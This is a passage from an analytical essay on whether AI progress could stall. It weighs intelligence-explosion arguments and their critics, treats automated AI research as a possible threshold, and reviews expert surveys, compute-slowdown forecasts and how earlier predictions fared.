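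The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the designers of the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation will be more than about 21% above the starting point. Diminishing returns could create a ceiling for self-improvement far below any limit set by physics.

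All three premises hold only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build better machines, such as war or a shortage of energy or money. Chalmers thought resources would probably last for many generations of superhuman AI, and that the most likely defeater was a decision not to build it. But an AI winter would also be a defeater, so his argument cannot rule out a winter before superhuman AI.

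### Returns on invested intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains the threshold with a nuclear reactor, though it does not offer the reactor as evidence about AI. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. If *k* is 0.9, a single neutron starts a chain of ten in total before the reaction dies out, and if *k* is 0.99, the chain reaches 100. If *k* is above 1, the number of neutrons keeps growing until something changes *k*.

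In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The number grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without those delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Delays would matter for AI as well, because better software takes effect much sooner than a new chip factory. Yudkowsky thought an AI might gain enough from quick improvements to invent faster ways of building hardware by the time those improvements ran out. That last step is the most speculative, since it assumes an AI could design working molecular factories with hardly any slow physical experiments.

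He also described the opposite case, an "intelligence fizzle", in which performance grows only with the logarithm of the work invested. With base-2 logarithms, a million units of work give a performance of about 20. Reinvesting that performance as 20 more units of work raises it by less than 0.0001.

Yudkowsky argued that an intelligence explosion was the more likely outcome. Human ancestors became much more intelligent without needing exponentially more evolution for each step, and an AI could use scientific advances to make its own brain larger and faster, which people have never been able to do. However, evolution did not have to train new models on a limited supply of chips, and improvements that evolved easily may be hard to engineer. The threshold for an explosion is also less sharp in growth models than in a nuclear reactor, because progress below it slows but does not stop.

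The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a simple ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes a "crossover" point after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself. Bostrom thought it very likely that a takeoff would take somewhere between minutes and years.

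In his most dramatic model, improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, so that recalcitrance is 1/*I*, where *I* is intelligence. If people contribute one unit of effort and the AI contributes *I* units, the rate of change is proportional to

(1 + *I*) × *I*

People alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. If the AI starts out contributing as much as they do, intelligence would double in 7.5 months and become infinite after 18 months.

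The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, an AI twice as smart does twice as much work on a problem twice as hard. Intelligence then rises by roughly the same amount each year, so there is no explosion.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that neither Bostrom nor Chalmers justifies such rapid growth. Bostrom cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence that improvement gets easier. But the number of transistors is not a measure of intelligence, and the research needed to keep up the doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chalmers notes that Turing, a somewhat better designer than the average person, designed computers, while most people design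 nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

Fast growth often ends. A well-known 1960 model fitted to past population figures predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Research also tends to get harder. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single component that is hard to improve can also hold back everything else.

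Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains. He challenges his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

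METR's time horizon now fits that description, but the ECI does not. Chalmers conceded that his argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. A better test is what the systems can do. For predicting a winter, the important question is whether they keep becoming useful to more people.

Ideas get harder to find, but that alone does not rule out an acceleration if AI adds research effort fast enough. Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues through many rounds of self-improvement. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. To reach general superhuman capability, AI must overtake the best human experts in the fields where it still trails them, and that gap is much smaller than the one between a human and a mouse. His objections therefore count more against an intelligence explosion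 than against superhuman AI.

A later paper, *rebooting the singularity*, defends the hypothesis with philosophical and empirical arguments. It defines the singularity more loosely, as a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. That could happen even if Thorstad is right that intelligence will never grow a thousandfold.

### Chollet's objections

Chollet mainly argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A gifted person who grew up alone in a jungle would achieve very little, and even the most brilliant people have not taken over the world. In his view, civilisation as a whole produces new technology, and the human brain was never a significant bottleneck in AI design. He also thought that self-improving systems always run into bottlenecks and resistance. Science, for example, had far more people and tools than before but still progressed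 at a roughly constant pace.

MIRI responded by imagining AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. Progress would hardly change if brains were not a bottleneck, but MIRI guessed that it might become 50 times as fast. It also guessed that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up human researchers by a factor of 5 at most. MIRI thus concedes that other inputs would cancel most of the gain in both cases. Its guess of 50 is also on the optimistic side, since Forethought's estimates of how well researchers can replace chips imply that 1,000 times as much labour would speed up progress by a factor of about 10 to 32.

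The reply also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially, instead of "having run out of wheat in 1200 CE", because people found ways around shortages. That is a good answer to the claim that every bottleneck is permanent, but it is less reassuring about timing, because some of those solutions took generations to find and investors would not wait that long.

MIRI's other main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. MIRI saw no reason why an AI could not do the same with scientific reasoning. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so the program could play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the machine. Chollet's point about surroundings is weak in areas like that, including much of mathematics and programming, but stronger in medicine, where nobody can simulate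 a patient well enough to replace a trial.

MIRI broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been no faster than linear, but blamed human bureaucracies and the need to educate every new scientist from scratch. AI would avoid the need to educate each scientist, since a lab can copy a trained model. Whether it would avoid the problems of bureaucracy depends on whether thousands of AI agents can work together better than thousands of people.

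### Whether automated research is a threshold

AI already contributes a great deal to its own development, so a threshold would have to require more than that. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets the threshold at a system that keeps improving without people, given only computing resources, power and data. The paper considers this radically different from today's systems, which improve particular components under human direction. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes counting an improvement as recursive only if it makes the system better at improving, so a higher score on some other task would not qualify.

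Full automation of AI research is the most natural candidate for a threshold, and in one respect it would be a real one. As long as people do some essential tasks, their labour limits how fast research can go. Automating the last few tasks would remove that limit, so it could matter more than automating all the others.

Other limits would remain, and some might get worse:

| Shortage | After full automation |
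|---|---|
| Researchers | Disappears, provided there are enough chips to run the AI researchers |
| Chips | May get worse, because AI researchers compete with experiments and customers for them |
| Experiments | Eases if AI chooses better ones, but a full-scale test still needs a full-scale training run |
| Time | Remains, because training takes months and a chip factory takes years |

AI researchers would also need a reliable way to tell whether their changes helped. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a model can learn from its own output as long as something independent decides what counts as success. This is hard in broad self-improvement, because the system that judges the work may need to improve as well. If AI also does the judging, it might optimise for its own mistaken standard or treat agreement among its copies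 as proof that it is right. People could check the results instead, but then human labour would again limit the pace.

Ord proves that a loop with separate rounds of improvement can reach infinite capability in a finite time only if the durations of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. A minimum length for each round therefore rules it out, as does a ceiling on capability. In one of his examples, capability grows far faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite, because the rounds do not get shorter. But AI doesn't need infinite capability to surpass people, so a loop with a slow start and a high ceiling could still produce superhuman AI.

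Progress could still stop after the threshold is passed, because a fully automated lab would need electricity and working chips, and its owners could run out of money for both. But a funding collapse would do less damage. When investors abandoned expert systems, companies lost the specialists who wrote the rules. A lab whose researchers are AIs could keep all of them for as long as it could afford to run them.

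## Surveys and forecasts of a stall

Surveys rarely ask people whether they expect an AI winter. Most ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and a late answer could reflect slow progress, a plateau, or a collapse in funding followed by a recovery.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

The most quoted evidence of pessimism is a survey by AAAI (2025), the society whose 1984 panel gave AI winters their name. The society asked 475 people whether "scaling up current AI approaches" was likely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, and 76% called it unlikely or very unlikely. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question covered every current approach, though Live Science's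 *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the result as being about language models.

The answers aren't a forecast of a stall, because the question didn't specify a date and someone who answered "unlikely" might expect researchers to find the missing methods within a few years. Labs were also trying methods besides scaling. OpenAI released its first reasoning models while the AAAI panel was still at work.

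In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But the question was conditional on science continuing undisrupted, which arguably rules out a severe winter.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters, who are forecasters whose predictions on other subjects have been unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists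 would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these answers imply an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. On that timetable, a ten-year winter that began now could end long before AGI arrived.

The panel's construction forecasts don't suggest a collapse, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the capacity of very large data centres to grow from 36 GW in 2024 to 92 GW in 2030. That is about 17% a year, far slower than recent growth in AI data centres. Some panellists attributed the build-out to a bubble.

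METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a much faster build-up of chips was unlikely, and rapid gains from better methods applied after pretraining more likely. When asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed.

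The 80% chance of no tripling covers both steady growth and a slowdown, so the chance of a slowdown alone is lower. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes a tripling seem more likely than it did in 2025.

Few questions are about an AI winter itself. In *What will be the value of the herein described AI winter index*, Anthony (2018) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the index's value at the end of 2021. The result was slightly above their forecast, but the question closed long before the present boom.

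### The case for a turning point around 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2025 that the years to 2030 are decisive. He said the biggest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $5 million and that costs had since risen by two and a half orders of magnitude, or about 316-fold, which gives $1.6 billion in 2025. Another 316-fold rise gives $500 billion in 2030, which he thought technology companies could not afford. So unless AI had begun to automate much of the economy by then, he expected "a bit of an AI winter", meaning at least a tapering off of progress, or in stricter terms a slowdown.

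His starting point was probably too high. If xAI rented H100s at $2 an hour and ran them at 40% of full speed, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $700 million. That would be a 140-fold rise in five years, and another such rise would bring the cost to about $100 billion in 2030. The four biggest spenders planned to invest more than seven times that amount in 2026 alone. But growth this fast would soon make up for a fivefold error, with the cost of a run reaching $500 billion before the end of 2032.

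Labs also have to pay for experiments and for serving customers. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that tripled every year, the bill would reach $4 trillion in 2030, more than 3% of the world's present output. In June 2026, nine forecasters on Metaculus gave a 70% chance that the top two labs would together earn over $1 trillion a year by 2030, but $1 trillion would cover only a quarter of OpenAI's bill. These figures support Kokotajlo's premise fairly well that spending can't keep multiplying for long without an economic transformation. But spending could stay very high after it stops multiplying, so the arithmetic implies slower growth in compute rather than a collapse of funding.

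One argument in the online discussion *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains* is that continuing the recent trend would require each leading company to have a 5 GW training system in 2028, and that investors would pay for this only if AI became much more capable first. By then the industry would depend on far more debt, so a slowdown after another round of impressive progress could do more damage than one that began soon.

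### Turning slower compute into lost years

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much later AI would reach particular time horizons if compute grew more slowly. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones equation with experimental compute as the only research input. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at *λ*/*β*, the return to research, times the growth rate of that compute. At that pace the extra experiments exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then

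growth rate of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute

where *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. They estimated *γ* at 0.454 and took 0.95 for *λ*/*β* from earlier work on OpenAI, so 1% more compute eventually brings a time horizon about 0.9% longer. Just over half of that gain comes directly from bigger training runs and the rest from better algorithms. When growth in compute halves, both parts halve.

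To test whether *γ* is constant, they compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, each of which used a single recipe. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, a straight line with a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattened at the top, partly because Meta trained its largest models on the same text as its smaller ones. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

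For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research spending since 2018 and added the company's own projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025. On these, compute keeps growing at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. They compared the results with a simple continuation of the seven-month doubling in time horizons:

| Milestone | Returns to training compute | Delay |
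|---|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, 50% success | Constant | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | Constant | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | Constant | 7 years |
| Week-long tasks, 50% success | Diminishing | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 slips by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 slips by four. In the last row, each further increase in compute achieves less, to reflect the flattening in the test.

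These are delays rather than plateaus, and they depend on leaving researchers out of the model. Adding human staff makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could make a much bigger difference. The model's assumption that research labour does not limit progress rules out a software intelligence explosion. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration counts against that assumption, although Tadepalli credits much of the acceleration to extra research compute.

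Faster progress before 2028 would also shrink the delays. In May 2026 METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take nearly six more doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes until late 2029. If 80% horizons double every 131 days, as 50% horizons recently have, it takes until about mid-2028, when OpenAI's projected slowdown would have barely begun. But *METR Time Horizons* suggests that growth in inference compute may be speeding up the recent pace temporarily.

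In 2025, Kwa and colleagues, who created the time horizon measure, expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms to offset part of the slowdown. They also thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

### Walls, successors and institutions

In January 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that AI progress could stall. "There is a clear possibility that we will hit a wall," he told the Guardian, as Milmo reports in *‘We could hit a wall’*. He meant an unforeseen difficulty that researchers could not solve quickly, and he thought it could cause a financial crash because investors were counting on steady progress. But he called this scenario unlikely and expected AI to keep advancing.

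Investors and analysts disagree about whether AI spending can pay off without AGI. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia thinks that only AGI can justify the spending proposed for the coming decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans told Milmo that AI could transform advertising, search and software without AGI, and that the sums were not outrageous next to the $600 billion a year spent on oil and gas extraction. If Cahn is right, even a moderate slowdown could bring on a winter. Evans's view implies that the industry could survive a plateau, though probably at a smaller size than investors had planned for.

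Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, estimates a chance of over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gives 30% for 2027. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the answer, but he based his estimate on public evidence. In one Anthropic test, models try to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast, while a person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On a broader task, adapting small models to do well on benchmarks, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, about half of what human teams had achieved.

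Clark concedes AI can't yet come up with radical new ideas. He thinks it may not need to, because most progress comes from scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against this when they traced most of the efficiency gains they measured to a single invention, the Transformer. Even if Clark is right, his automated researchers would need chips for their experiments, and they would arrive at about the time OpenAI expected its compute to grow more slowly.

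In Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), a debate with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Kokotajlo described a way to estimate how much that would matter. He compared a lab whose AI researchers think 30 times as fast as people to an ordinary lab that runs 30 times as fast on a thirtieth of the compute. His team asked researchers how much having a thirtieth of their compute would slow them down. Using the answers along with other methods, the team estimated that AI slightly better than the best human researchers would speed up AI research about 25-fold.

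Narayanan replied that most work is less like chess, where computing power sets the limit, than like writing, where knowledge of the world matters more and people disagree about what is good. He also expected businesses, laws and habits to take decades to adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), he, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

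On that view, a winter could come without any technical stall if customers adopt AI too slowly for investors who have already paid for the data centres. Competition could have a similar effect. Gary Marcus compares AI companies to airlines, which have high costs and small margins (Fortune, 2026). An industry like that can survive for decades, as airlines have, but it could hardly triple its spending every year.

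### How earlier forecasts fared

At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in careers in AI, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast | Result |
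|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

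Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was outdated. Revenue also grew 4.8-fold in a year, when many of them had assumed it would double or triple.

The experts on LEAP have been further off. In late 2025, their median forecast for AI's score on a hard programming benchmark was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though on a small set of problems. The panel also expected private investment in AI to reach $260 billion worldwide by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports $285.9 billion in 2025 in the United States alone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a median estimate of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. By November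 2026, AI had settled half of the one on quantum Yang–Mills theory.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared predictions that experts and superforecasters made in 2022 about AI and other global risks. On the 38 questions that had since been settled, the two groups did about equally well.

Investment grew in these years, which also limits what this record can show about a winter. Anyone who forecast by extending the trend in investment or benchmark scores would have done well, but would have missed a crash if one had come.

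*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, put the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous forecast, mostly because the group had improved its model of how AI speeds up research. A month later Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, published predictions for 2026, but within weeks she judged her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.
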